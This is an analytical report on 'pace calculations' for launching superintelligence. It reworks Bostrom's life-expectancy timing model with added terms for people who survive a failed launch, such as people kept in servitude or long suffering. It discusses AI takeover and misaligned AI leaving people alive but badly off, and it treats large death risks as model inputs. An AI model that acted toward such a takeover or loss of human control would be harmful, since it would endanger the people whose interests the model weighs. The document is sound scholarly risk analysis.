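# Harms other than death in arguments about AI pace and living people's interests

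## The argument about AI pace from the interests of people alive today

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. People disagree about how soon to build and deploy it. Much of the disagreement is factual: how likely such a system is to go wrong, and whether more years of work would make it safer. But some of it is about whose interests count. A few writers consider only the roughly eight billion people alive now, and try to estimate when launching advanced AI would do them the most good. This report calls such an estimate a pace calculation. The launch is the moment superintelligent AI goes into wide use. These writers model it as a single event, although it would probably be gradual. An AI catastrophe is a launch after which people die, or permanently lose control to AI systems or to the few people who command them.

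Calculations about the pace of AI often favour launching at levels of risk that most people would find appalling, partly because of their ethical assumptions.

### Whose interests count

In one hypothetical case, a virus makes every human infertile but does no other harm. Everyone alive lives out a normal lifespan, and then humanity is extinct. In another, a plague kills a billion people, after which the population recovers.

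On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad depending on how it affects people who will exist regardless of the choice, and creating new people is not in itself a benefit. The plague is much worse on this view because it kills a billion people. The virus kills no one, though it deprives the living of their hopes of children and probably of a comfortable old age. On an impersonal view, the good lives that would have come later also count, whoever would have lived them, so the virus is far worse because it prevents all later generations from existing.

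Individual deaths are central to the person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because eight billion people would die, and eight billion separate deaths from heart disease and cancer are terrible in much the same way. The impersonal view makes extinction itself central because it is the only event from which no later generation could recover.

In practice, the person-affecting view mostly protects people alive now, even though somebody will be alive in 2150 whatever happens. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the reason. A choice big enough to change the far future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so two different AI policies would lead to two different sets of people. A woman born in 2150 under the fast policy could hardly complain that the slow one would have been better for her, because under the slow one she would never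 have been born.

The same paper is also the standard statement of the impersonal side. Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ humans at a time, even if they all had biological bodies, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this reasoning, a few decades of caution about AI would sacrifice almost none of the future's value.

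If the calculation excludes future generations, the figure of ten million years no longer applies, leaving a comparison between two ways living people can die.

### Counting in life years

Writers on AI pace make that comparison using a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health is multiplied by a weight between 0, which is as bad as being dead, and 1, so ten years at a weight of 0.5 equal five QALYs. Some scales also allow negative weights for conditions worse than death. Health economists get the weights by asking people what they would trade for better health. In one common method, the standard gamble, a respondent chooses between continuing to live in ill health and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. The highest risk of death they would accept shows how bad they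 consider the ill health to be.

Health services use QALYs to decide which treatments are worth their price. In a calculation about AI pace, QALYs put length and quality of life on one scale, so that forty more years of ordinary life can be compared with a chance of several centuries in excellent health. One criticism of the unit is that adding up QALYs assumes people are neutral about risk, and many are not.

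### The case for speed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die each day from "disease, aging, and other tragedies". Demographic data support this figure. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, report 63 million deaths in 2025, or about 173,000 a day, in a world of 8.2 billion people.

A superintelligence aligned with human interests might end most of this. Bostrom expects it to speed up biology and medicine so much that it could cure every disease and restore the old to youthful health. If people's risk of dying stayed permanently at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, the average person could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Nobody knows whether medicine can do this, with or without AI. But the argument requires only a large gain, even if it is less than 1,400 years,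 that living people will miss if it comes too late. On that assumption, each year of delay leads to tens of millions of deaths.

Bostrom disagrees with the comparison critics often make between the AI race and Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. He instead compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how bad the disease is, how much the patient minds risk, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. In the case of AI, the disease is ageing and ordinary mortality, and waiting for a better surgeon means waiting while researchers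 make AI safer.

Bostrom's surgery analogy is a fair correction to the roulette picture, since everyone alive today will die under the status quo. Its timescale fits less well, because the heart patient has months to live, while Bostrom estimates that the average living person has about forty years. Waiting a decade for a better surgeon carries little risk for a healthy student but a lot for an eighty-year-old. Bostrom accepts this and says the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

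The comparison with surgery also obscures what worries people most about AI risk, which is that everyone could die at once. A failed operation kills only the patient. That difference is nearly all that matters on the impersonal view, but it hardly matters on the person-affecting view, because a one-in-ten chance of dying is the same to the person who faces it whether or not everyone else would die too.

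### The case for delay, in the same terms

People can want a slower pace without caring about distant generations. A launch that goes wrong kills the people that moving faster is meant to save. They lose their remaining decades and the long lives they might have had after a later, safer launch.

Suppose a successful launch would immediately stop nearly all deaths, an assumption that favors speed. Delaying it by a year would then result in roughly 63 million more deaths, or 0.8% of everyone alive. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone would cause 820 million deaths in expectation, as many as ordinarily occur in thirteen years. Waiting a year therefore reduces expected deaths if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

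On the person-affecting view, whether to move fast depends on how quickly the danger falls with time, so an optimist and a pessimist about safety research can share every moral premise and still disagree. Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then hold it back briefly, typically for months or a few years, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also lists many ways a badly made pause could do harm. Still, in the simplest version of his model, where the only choice is between launching now and never launching, people alive today should accept any risk of annihilation below about 97%.

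### Who has argued this way

The argument is older than the current debate about AI. In a section of *Astronomical Waste* on person-affecting views, Bostrom wrote that someone who holds such a view must balance the risk of people "dying of old age" against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species. He thought this should lead such a person to emphasise speed. For years, far more readers focused on the other half of the paper.

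Damon Binder (2021) built a minimal model of when to launch superintelligence. It compares the background risk that humanity faces each year without superintelligence with the one-off risk of launching it. The best time to launch is roughly when waiting another year would reduce the launch risk by no more than that year's background risk. Binder was concerned with humanity's survival, for which the background risk is small, perhaps a tenth of a per cent a year. But he noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival face a much higher background risk, and so should be willing to launch sooner and accept a higher launch risk. He found this worrying, but later writers made it central to the argument from living people's interests.

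The economist Charles Jones used growth theory to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) found that the answer depends on what those benefits are. If AI brings only faster growth, and extra income soon adds little to people's welfare, the society should accept very little risk: about 5% in one typical case and 2% in another. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to between 25% and 30%. Extra income matters less as people get richer, whereas extra years of life are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The calculation is not strictly person-affecting, since it adds up welfare over a population that future births replenish. But it showed economists how much the result depends on longer lives, and a leading journal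 published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, has made the most general case for speed. He distrusts any argument that rests on effects billions of years away, because experts can barely predict a housing law's effects over twenty years. He also argues that the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* does not apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave a dead planet, but AI systems that did so would presumably build a civilisation of their own. The certain loss would be the eight billion people now alive, and Barnett thinks the decision should rest on their interests. He adds that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure ageing, so the same systems would bring both the danger and the benefit.

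The step about an AI civilisation is the weakest because it assumes that such a civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, which nobody has shown. But a person-affecting argument doesn't need that step.

Barnett favours acceleration, but he would gladly accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay that cut it by only one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At the 2025 death rate the figure is closer to 630 million, but one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to only 82 million expected deaths, so his conclusion still holds. His support for acceleration also rests on his empirical beliefs that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it. He grants that somebody who put the risk above one half would have good reason to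 wait.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, contains the fullest pace calculation so far. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström called its restriction to people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who is known for his work on humanity's long-term future. His more substantive complaint was that living people care about more than their own years of good life. Häggström himself cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation leaves out that concern, although it belongs to somebody who is alive now. This objection seems right, and it means that a person-affecting view need not be as narrow as the calculations built on it. In a note above the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that anybody who wants to know the best timeline all things considered must also weigh important factors that he had left out.

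Harms other than death also concern people alive today directly, but the surgery comparison leaves them out, since its patient either recovers or dies. A real bypass patient may have a stroke and live for years unable to walk or speak, and would want to know the odds of that before deciding on surgery. Some of the people who shaped the argument recognized this omission. Binder left outcomes of vast suffering out of his model to keep it simple, and Barnett allows that such outcomes could justify delay if misaligned AI made them likely. It remains to be asked whether the case for speed holds if AI could leave people alive but badly off.

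## What a calculation that counts only deaths includes and leaves out

Bostrom's models count death as the only harm an AI catastrophe can do. He sets them out openly enough that anyone can rework the numbers to see which assumptions favour an early launch, and at what point the calculation leaves out the people who might survive a bad launch.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes the average living person has 40 more years, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73 years) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With it, he assumes the death rate stays at a young adult's 0.07% a year, which gives about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007).

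Suppose that a launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, and otherwise gives everyone the long life. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the model's risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe below which launching comes out ahead.

The threshold is so high because a 1,400-year life is 35 times as long as the 40 years at risk. If AI medicine added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. If the calculation also weighted years by quality, and a year after launch were twice as good as a year now, the threshold would rise to 98.6% for the 1,400-year life and 67% for the 60-year one.

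### Choosing a launch date

In the timing model, the launch can wait while researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Before launch, they die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 (2.5%) a year. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m₁, or 1/1,400 a year. Launching today carries a risk p₀ of catastrophe. Safety work reduces that risk by the same proportion every year, so launching after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt), where r measures the speed of progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

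A person's life expectancy, if the launch comes after t years, is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years that follow success. Bostrom finds the best date by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero:

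t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the bracket comes to 1.07 and its logarithm to 0.071, so the best wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk is 18.6%. The wait is short because the benefit and harm of waiting are nearly equal from the start. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5% of people die each year, and a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so each year of waiting deprives about 2% of people of a long life they would otherwise have had. The exact date also makes little difference, since launching at once gives 1,120 expected years and waiting eight months gives about 1,121.

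The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's standard figures is too high for this purpose, and the result depends heavily on it. The actual rate for 2025 was less than 0.8%, so his figures make a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be. A constant rate of 1/40 gets the average remaining lifetime right, but it spreads the deaths evenly over the years, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Only deaths during the wait count against waiting. Bostrom recognises the general principle, since he says that a coming breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine could justify a much longer delay. With the actual death rate in the same formula, the best wait in the example is about eleven years instead of eight months, or slightly less if one allows for today's population growing older.

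He then adds two refinements. One is time discounting, which gives less weight to years of life that lie further in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. The other refinement lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier date. These are the best waits in Bostrom's tables when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year:

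| Version of the model | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With 3% discounting and later life twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |

(One entry elsewhere in the tables is wrong, as a reader who recomputed them found. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year should give a wait of 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

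A better future justifies an earlier launch, but only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would justify launching today only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that, waiting is worthwhile because it improves the chance of reaching that future.

In the more elaborate models, safety work advances very quickly for some weeks or months after researchers have the finished system, then quickly for about a year, more slowly for several years, and barely at all after that. Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, and the decision to launch can depend on their results. A system with a 30% risk of causing catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time.

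### After a failed launch

None of these refinements changes the value given to life after a failed launch, which is zero. The formula for life expectancy multiplies the chance of success by 1,400 years and has no term for years lived after a failure. Bostrom states in an appendix that after a catastrophe "only pre-AGI life contributes". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can, and for his purposes Bostrom doesn't separate it from superintelligence.) The quality weights can't account for suffering after a failure, because there are only two, one for life before launch and one for life after a successful launch, and he requires both to be positive. Somebody who survived a failed launch and spent another fifty years in a prison camp would therefore score zero for those years, the same as somebody the AI had killed.

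Zero is the right value for the years after people lose control to AI systems if those people die, but it could be badly wrong in either direction if they survive. Survivors living in comfort would have many good years that the model ignores, and survivors in agony would have years of negative value.

The model also leaves some doubt about which outcomes count as failures. In his conclusions, Bostrom says his risk figure is the probability that AI causes human extinction. Taken literally, that makes everything short of extinction a success. If a dictator used AI to enslave every living person without killing anyone, the formula would still assign each of them 1,400 good years. Bostrom plainly doesn't mean this, because elsewhere he describes a successful launch as one in which the AI is aligned. But a launch that goes wrong and leaves people alive fits neither his definition of failure nor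 his definition of success. Anyone who puts a published estimate of extinction risk into the model counts all such launches as successes.

Note 21 partly addresses this problem by letting the risk figure be the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so that a catastrophe can kill some people and spare others. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter asked who would accept killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises with risks up to that level under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology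 advance, even if the totals match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes.

Bostrom devotes one sentence to people who survive a misaligned launch, and he treats their survival as a reason to tolerate more risk. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above the threshold for extinction, "plausibly as high as 100%". His note 22 refers to writers who doubt that an AI takeover would kill everyone.

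Suppose that misalignment is certain and that it kills half of humanity. The expected fraction killed is 50%, far below 97%, so the model favours launching, but only because it assigns 1,400 good years to each survivor. If the survivors lived an ordinary 40 years, the launch would cut average life expectancy from 40 years to 20. For a 100% chance of misalignment to be tolerable, the misaligned AI must not only spare people but also give many of them its medicine and treat them well enough that centuries of life are worth having. This is possible, but the paper offers no argument for it, and doubt about whether everyone would die is not an argument for it.

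### The servitude objection

The LessWrong commenter cousin_it also considered survivors and reached the opposite conclusion. cousin_it wrote that Bostrom's argument compares ordinary life and death, long life for everyone, and death for everyone, but leaves out "a neglected fourth possibility", that AI makes things much worse than killing everyone would, such as by leaving large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. cousin_it thinks outcomes like this are typical of near misses, in which AI is partly aligned, so it keeps people alive but treats them badly. cousin_it also counts as a near miss a case that looks like success from the inside, in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and it lets them dominate everyone else forever.

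That case is a problem for the model, which assumes that the benefits of an aligned AI reach everybody. The technical work has succeeded, so the AI does what its owners want, and it may well cure ageing. Bostrom treats the question of which countries or individuals would gain most as outside the paper's scope. Another commenter pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatments, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Servitude would be worse than exclusion from the treatments, because it would leave the rest of humanity worse off than they are today.

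Some readers found the prospect of servitude far-fetched. One replied that rulers will have no economic reason to keep servants when machines are better than people at everything, a large difference from the history cousin_it had appealed to. The answer in the thread was that economics isn't the point, because powerful people want to feel dominant. Another reader imagined an emperor who provides a luxurious utopia and brainwashes its inhabitants into gratitude, and thought this arguably far better than today's world of death and suffering. These readers disagreed about how likely servitude is and how bad it would be. A pace calculation would need estimates of both, and Bostrom's has no term for either.

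Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related complaint that ordinary people have preferences that QALYs don't capture, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and perhaps wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He answered that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already treat most technology, and to some extent their institutions, as black boxes. This is a reasonable answer about understanding, but it doesn't address control, since people can understand who rules them and still be unable to do anything about it. Häggström makes much the same criticism as Kulveit. In a calculation that measures only well-being, losing all say over one's own life counts only to the extent that it makes that life shorter or less pleasant.

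### Whether servitude is "arcane"

One reader defended the omission of vast suffering as deliberate. Bostrom limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations, meaning ordinary secular ones that most educated people today would understand and not find weird. He sets aside the rest as arcane. The reader thinks outcomes of vast suffering count as arcane, and reads the paper as an analysis of only lives saved and lost.

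One commenter in the thread wrote, "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane. They occur every day," and argued that the medicine Bostrom hopes for would also make it possible to do far worse things to people than anyone can do now. For example, someone who can repair any damage to a body can also keep a prisoner alive indefinitely.

Bostrom's list of arcane matters includes theology, aliens, the idea that people live in a simulation, anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer), infinite ethics, unorthodox decision theories, the moral status of digital minds, and trade between superintelligences. Neither servitude nor human suffering appears on it. Servitude is mundane by his definition, which is a better guide than the open-ended "and whatnot" that closes the list. Every educated person knows what slavery and dictatorship are, and most would find them easier to imagine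 than a life of 1,400 years. The reader who defended the omission partly concedes this, suggesting that people could easily discuss the danger as the permanent victory of their political enemies, which governments and AI companies already worry about. Some scenarios of suffering are arcane, such as those that involve digital minds or conflict between superintelligences.

The paper also mentions oppression, but only as a danger of pausing. Bostrom writes that a pause on AI that exempted the military might raise the risk of AI-assisted coups and of power concentrating in a few hands. Enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that moves the future in a totalitarian direction, and a global ban might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. In the LessWrong discussion, he also counted nuclear war and a breakdown of order among the dangers of waiting, because these could be devastating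 for living people even if humanity later recovered. These concerns are sensible, but he has no corresponding list for launching, which would give whoever controlled a superintelligence a stronger means of oppression than any pause would. One variant of the timing model lets the death rate double while a finished system waits for launch, as it might in a major war, and this shortens the best pause. But no formula accounts for oppression, whether from pausing or launching.

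Häggström quotes the passage on arcane matters but doesn't raise servitude. He objects to limiting the analysis to people alive today, which he calls "a kind of deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer that a reckless-looking recommendation follows from the person-affecting view and is not his own. Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he would not endorse that view all things considered, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Neither disclaimer answers the concern about servitude, because the people enslaved after a launch in the next few decades would mostly be people alive now, whose interests the paper is meant to measure.

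Bostrom answered several critics in the thread, but not cousin_it. In August 2026 the paper was still marked version 1.0, though he had softened one sentence in the LessWrong text. He changed "clear", the word used in the PDF, to "plausible" in the claim that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon.

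## Adding survivors to the calculation

Bostrom's model needs only one more term to take account of people who survive a bad launch. He doesn't include one, so the extension below is a reworking of his model and not his own proposal. It starts from Appendix C of Bostrom's paper, which already has quality weights and a discount rate, and adds the years people live after a launch goes wrong. The extended model has four main quantities:

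- A is the value of never launching, which is 40 QALYs on Bostrom's standard figures.
- C is the value of life after a successful launch, or 1,400 QALYs.
- D is the value of surviving a catastrophe, meaning the QALYs a living person can expect to have left after one, with death counted as zero.
- B is the annual death rate before launch (m₀) plus the discount rate. Without discounting it is 2.5%.

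D is an average over everyone alive at the launch, including the people the catastrophe kills. Bostrom's model is the special case in which D is zero, either because everyone dies or because the survivors' good and bad years cancel out.

### Launch or never

A launch with a risk p of catastrophe leads to C with probability 1 − p and to D with probability p. It beats never launching if

(1 − p)C + pD > A

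The left side equals C − p(C − D). Success is better than catastrophe, so C − D is positive, and dividing by it gives the risk threshold:

p < (C − A)/(C − D)

The threshold is Bostrom's 97% when D is zero. It falls to 1,360/2,800, or 49%, when D is −1,400, meaning that an average catastrophe is as bad as a success is good.

The threshold cannot rise much. It reaches 100% when D equals A, because people who expect as many QALYs after a catastrophe as they would have without a launch lose nothing by launching. Bostrom's remark that even certain misalignment might be tolerable therefore holds if people have, on average, at least 40 QALYs left after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe kills half of humanity, the survivors need an average of at least 80 QALYs each.

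*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a short online post, describes a hypothetical 55-year-old who can either accept a 50% risk of death for a chance at millennia of bliss or live another 15 to 50 years. The gamble might make sense for a selfish person. If ordinary life offers 30 more years and success offers 1,400, it makes sense as long as D, the value of failure, is above −1,340. The possibility of terrible survival would have to make failure nearly as bad as success is good before this person should refuse.

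At lower risks, D has to be worse still. With a 20% risk and Bostrom's figures, never launching is better only if D is below −5,400, which is nearly four times the value of 1,400 good years, but negative. So for people who put the risk at 20% or less, counting survivors will seldom determine whether to launch at all, though it has more effect on when to launch.

### How long to wait

If the launch comes after t years, the risk has fallen to p = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r measures the speed of safety progress. The expected value for a living person is then

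E(t) = A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + e^(−Bt) × [(1 − p)C + pD]

The first term covers life before the launch, and the second covers the launch itself. The only change from Bostrom's formula is the pD at the end.

Differentiating E(t) shows that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

rp(C − D) > B × [(1 − p)C + pD − A]

The left side is the gain from waiting. The risk falls at a rate of rp a year, and each unit of avoided risk is worth the difference in value between a success and a catastrophe. The right side is the loss from postponing a launch that is better than no launch. A negative D raises the left side, because a catastrophe is worse, and lowers the right side, because a launch at the current risk is worth less.

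Moving every term that contains p to the left gives

p(B + r)(C − D) > B(C − A)

Waiting should therefore stop when the risk has fallen to

p* = B(C − A)/((B + r)(C − D))

To find the date, set p₀e^(−rt) equal to p* and take logarithms, which gives t = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*). D appears only once in p*, in the factor C − D, where Bostrom has C. Replacing C with C − D therefore changes the best wait by

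(1/r) × ln((C − D)/C) = (1/r) × ln(1 − D/C) years

This is the full change if the best wait is longer than zero both with and without the extra term. The wait can't be negative, so if launching now is already best for someone, the best launch date can't move any earlier, however comfortable the survivors would be.

The table applies both results to the earlier example, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, without discounting.

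| D | A life with this value | Launch beats never launching if the risk is below | Waiting should stop at a risk of | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +140 | 1,400 years at a weight of 0.1 | (any risk is acceptable) | 20.7% | none |
| +40 | 40 ordinary years | 100% | 19.2% | 5 months |
| 0 | immediate death | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| −140 | 1,400 years at a weight of −0.1 | 88% | 16.9% | 1.6 years |
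| −1,400 | 1,400 years at a weight of −1 | 49% | 9.3% | 7.3 years |

The direction of the death-only calculation's error depends on the sign of D. The calculation leads to too much caution if people would on average be better off after a catastrophe than dead, and to launching too soon if they would be worse off.

In both results, adding D has the same effect as multiplying the risk by 1 − D/C and then using Bostrom's original formula. When D is −1,400, the multiplier is 2, so a 40% risk calls for a wait of 13.8 years, the same as an 80% risk in his table. The extra wait is the time safety work takes to reduce the risk by the same factor. For a multiplier of 2, that is 6.6 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, or one year if it falls by 50% a year.

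This also shows when D makes no difference to the date. Doubling a 5% risk gives 10%, which is still below the 18.6% at which waiting should stop, so launching now is still best. D would have to be below about −3,800 for any wait to be worthwhile. Slow safety progress has a similar effect, because a horrible outcome is a reason to wait only if waiting makes it less likely. If a 20% risk falls by only 1% a year, launching now is best in the model even when D is −1,400, since the ordinary deaths during a wait outweigh the gain in safety.

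In the table, a positive D changes the wait much less than a negative one, by eight months at most, but only because the wait was short to begin with. At a 50% risk, the death-only calculation calls for a wait of 9.4 years. If D were +700, because half of the people caught in a catastrophe went on to live 1,400 good years, the best wait would fall to 2.8 years. Somebody who expects misaligned AI to treat people kindly can fairly object that counting its survivors as dead exaggerates the case for delay.

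With the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's, the best wait in the example is about eleven years before adjusting for D. The adjustment doesn't depend on the death rate, so it adds to or subtracts from this longer wait. The best wait becomes about ten years when D is +140, and between seventeen and eighteen when D is −1,400. A modestly positive D therefore no longer removes the reason to wait.

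In one refinement, Bostrom represents people's reluctance to gamble with their lives by raising a person's total QALYs to a power, typically 0.74. The extra term could make that total negative, and a negative number raised to that power isn't a real number, so the function would need a different form to cover lives worse than death. The formulas here also treat D as fixed, although delay may reduce some kinds of catastrophe more than others.

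### An average over catastrophes

Catastrophes could differ enormously, and D is their average, with each outcome weighted by its share of the total. Suppose that half of all catastrophes kill everyone, 45% leave people to live out 40 ordinary years in comfort, and 5% keep people alive for 1,400 years at a weight of −1. Then

D = 0.50 × 0 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.05 × (−1,400) = 18 − 70 = −52

In this example, D is negative even though comfortable survival is nine times as likely as miserable survival. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about a year. The miserable outcomes would outweigh the comfortable ones even if they made up only 1.3% of catastrophes.

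This result comes entirely from the difference in lifespan. A bad year counts as much as a good one, but the miserable people live 35 times as long as the comfortable survivors. If the comfortable survivors also received the life-extending medicine, they would contribute 0.45 × 1,400, or 630, and D would be +560. Whether comfortable survivors live for decades or centuries can therefore matter more than whether terrible outcomes make up 1% or 5% of catastrophes. Anyone who argues that D is positive or negative needs a view on who gets the medicine.

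Once the calculation includes survivors, p must cover every catastrophe, not only extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival states deciding whether to race to superintelligence, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe. It notes that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, and that forecasts of wider catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, are significantly higher. The 15% and 5% figures come from different surveys and definitions, but as an illustration, if both were right, people would survive two out of three catastrophes.

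If every survivor gets 1,400 good years, D is two thirds of C, so a 15% risk is equivalent to a 5% risk in the death-only model. The effective risk would be the full 15% if survival were no better than death, and 25% if every survivor lived 1,400 years at a weight of −1. With safety progress of 10% a year, launching now is best at an effective risk of 5% or 15%, and waiting 2.8 years is best at 25%.

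No published timing model appears to include a term for D, but some earlier work comes close. *Critique my Model*, a post by the maker of Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, estimates how many QALYs a completely selfish person could expect if a single AGI came to dominate the world. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about −300 to 1,600, so it includes the negative outcomes that Bostrom later left out.

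Its result, however, combines good and bad outcomes into one figure, roughly (1 − p)C + pD, so it can't serve as a value for D. It also includes no comparison with a world without AGI, so it can't be used to judge timing. The author assumed that bad outcomes were both less likely and less intense than good ones, but wrote that it "would be incredibly significant" if this was wrong, and asked readers to challenge it. The author later added a note that readers' comments had made the model somewhat outdated.

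*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an AI takeover and extinction as separate events that can be years apart. It calculates how long people would have to survive after a takeover for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everybody's welfare, to be indifferent between having transformative AI and doing without it. D measures both how long people survive and how well they live, so a long survival raises D only if those years are better than being dead.

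### Long good lives and long bad ones

The argument for speed rests mostly on how long people would live after a success, but the same medicine could also prolong miserable lives. *ai and non existence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if advanced AI could prolong human life for billions of years, the worst case would be extreme suffering on that timescale rather than death.

Long bad lives seem much less likely than long good ones. Most people want to live longer and would use the medicine if they could get it, whereas somebody would have to choose to keep a suffering person alive, or have some other reason to maintain the body and not care about the suffering. Long bad lives should still be included in the calculation, with a low weight. It would be inconsistent to assume that superintelligence can extend life by centuries when calculating C and then to assume that nobody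 could live more than a few decades when calculating D.

Longer lives also affect the two calculations differently. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary and could as easily have been a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. In the death-only model without discounting, a longer life after success pushes the threshold for launching now rather than never toward 100%. Counting survivors' bad lives doesn't change that limit if those lives stay short. If they lengthen in proportion, the threshold approaches 1/(1 − D/C) instead, which is 50% when an average catastrophe is as bad as success is good, and 91% when it is a tenth as bad.

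D also remains important under discounting. At 3% a year, 1,400 good years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 1,400 years at a weight of −1 shrink to about −33. D/C is −1 with or without discounting, so the adjustment to the wait stays the same.

Discounting makes bad lives more important when they are shorter than good ones, because it reduces the weight of the most distant years the most. Forty years at a weight of −1 are worth −40 without discounting, which is only 3% of the size of C and adds about three months to the wait in the example. At a 3% discount rate, they are worth about −18, or 56% of the size of C, and the best wait then rises from 2.6 years to 6.8. For a person who cares much less about the distant future, decades of misery that would begin soon count for more against the chance of living to see that future.

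People can also be oppressed without superintelligence, so a fair value for A would be lower. Without discounting, this makes little difference as long as life extension depends on superintelligence, because a dictator who can't prolong his subjects' lives can do them terrible harm for decades but not for centuries. Even if never launching meant 40 years at a weight of −1 for everyone, A would fall only from 40 to −40. With D at −1,400, the threshold for launching would rise from 49% to 51%.

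The best objection to a large negative D, raised in *Possible Divergence*, is that people could refuse to go on living. The paper says that risks of vast suffering could change a selfish person's calculation, but that people may believe they would recognise such an outcome as it emerged and could end their lives first. If everyone could do this, no outcome would be worse than zero for anybody. In the mixture above, the terrible 5% would count as zero and D would rise from −52 to +18.

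But this requires people to recognise what is happening while they are still free to act, and an AI or a ruler that controls their bodies and surroundings may not let them die. People also stay alive in awful conditions for their children, out of fear, or because they hope, sometimes wrongly, that things will improve. An exit that works for only some people raises D but doesn't guarantee that D stays at or above zero. In the mixture, the exit would have to spare about three quarters of the people in the terrible outcomes before the comfortable survivors outweighed the rest.

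## How many people would live through an AI takeover

D, the value of surviving a catastrophe, can be further from zero when more people survive. Suppose an AI takeover kills 90% of people and the rest live 1,400 years at a weight of −1. D is then −140, which adds about eleven months to the best wait if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. If the takeover kills only half of people and the survivors live equally badly, D is −700 and the extra wait is nearly four years.

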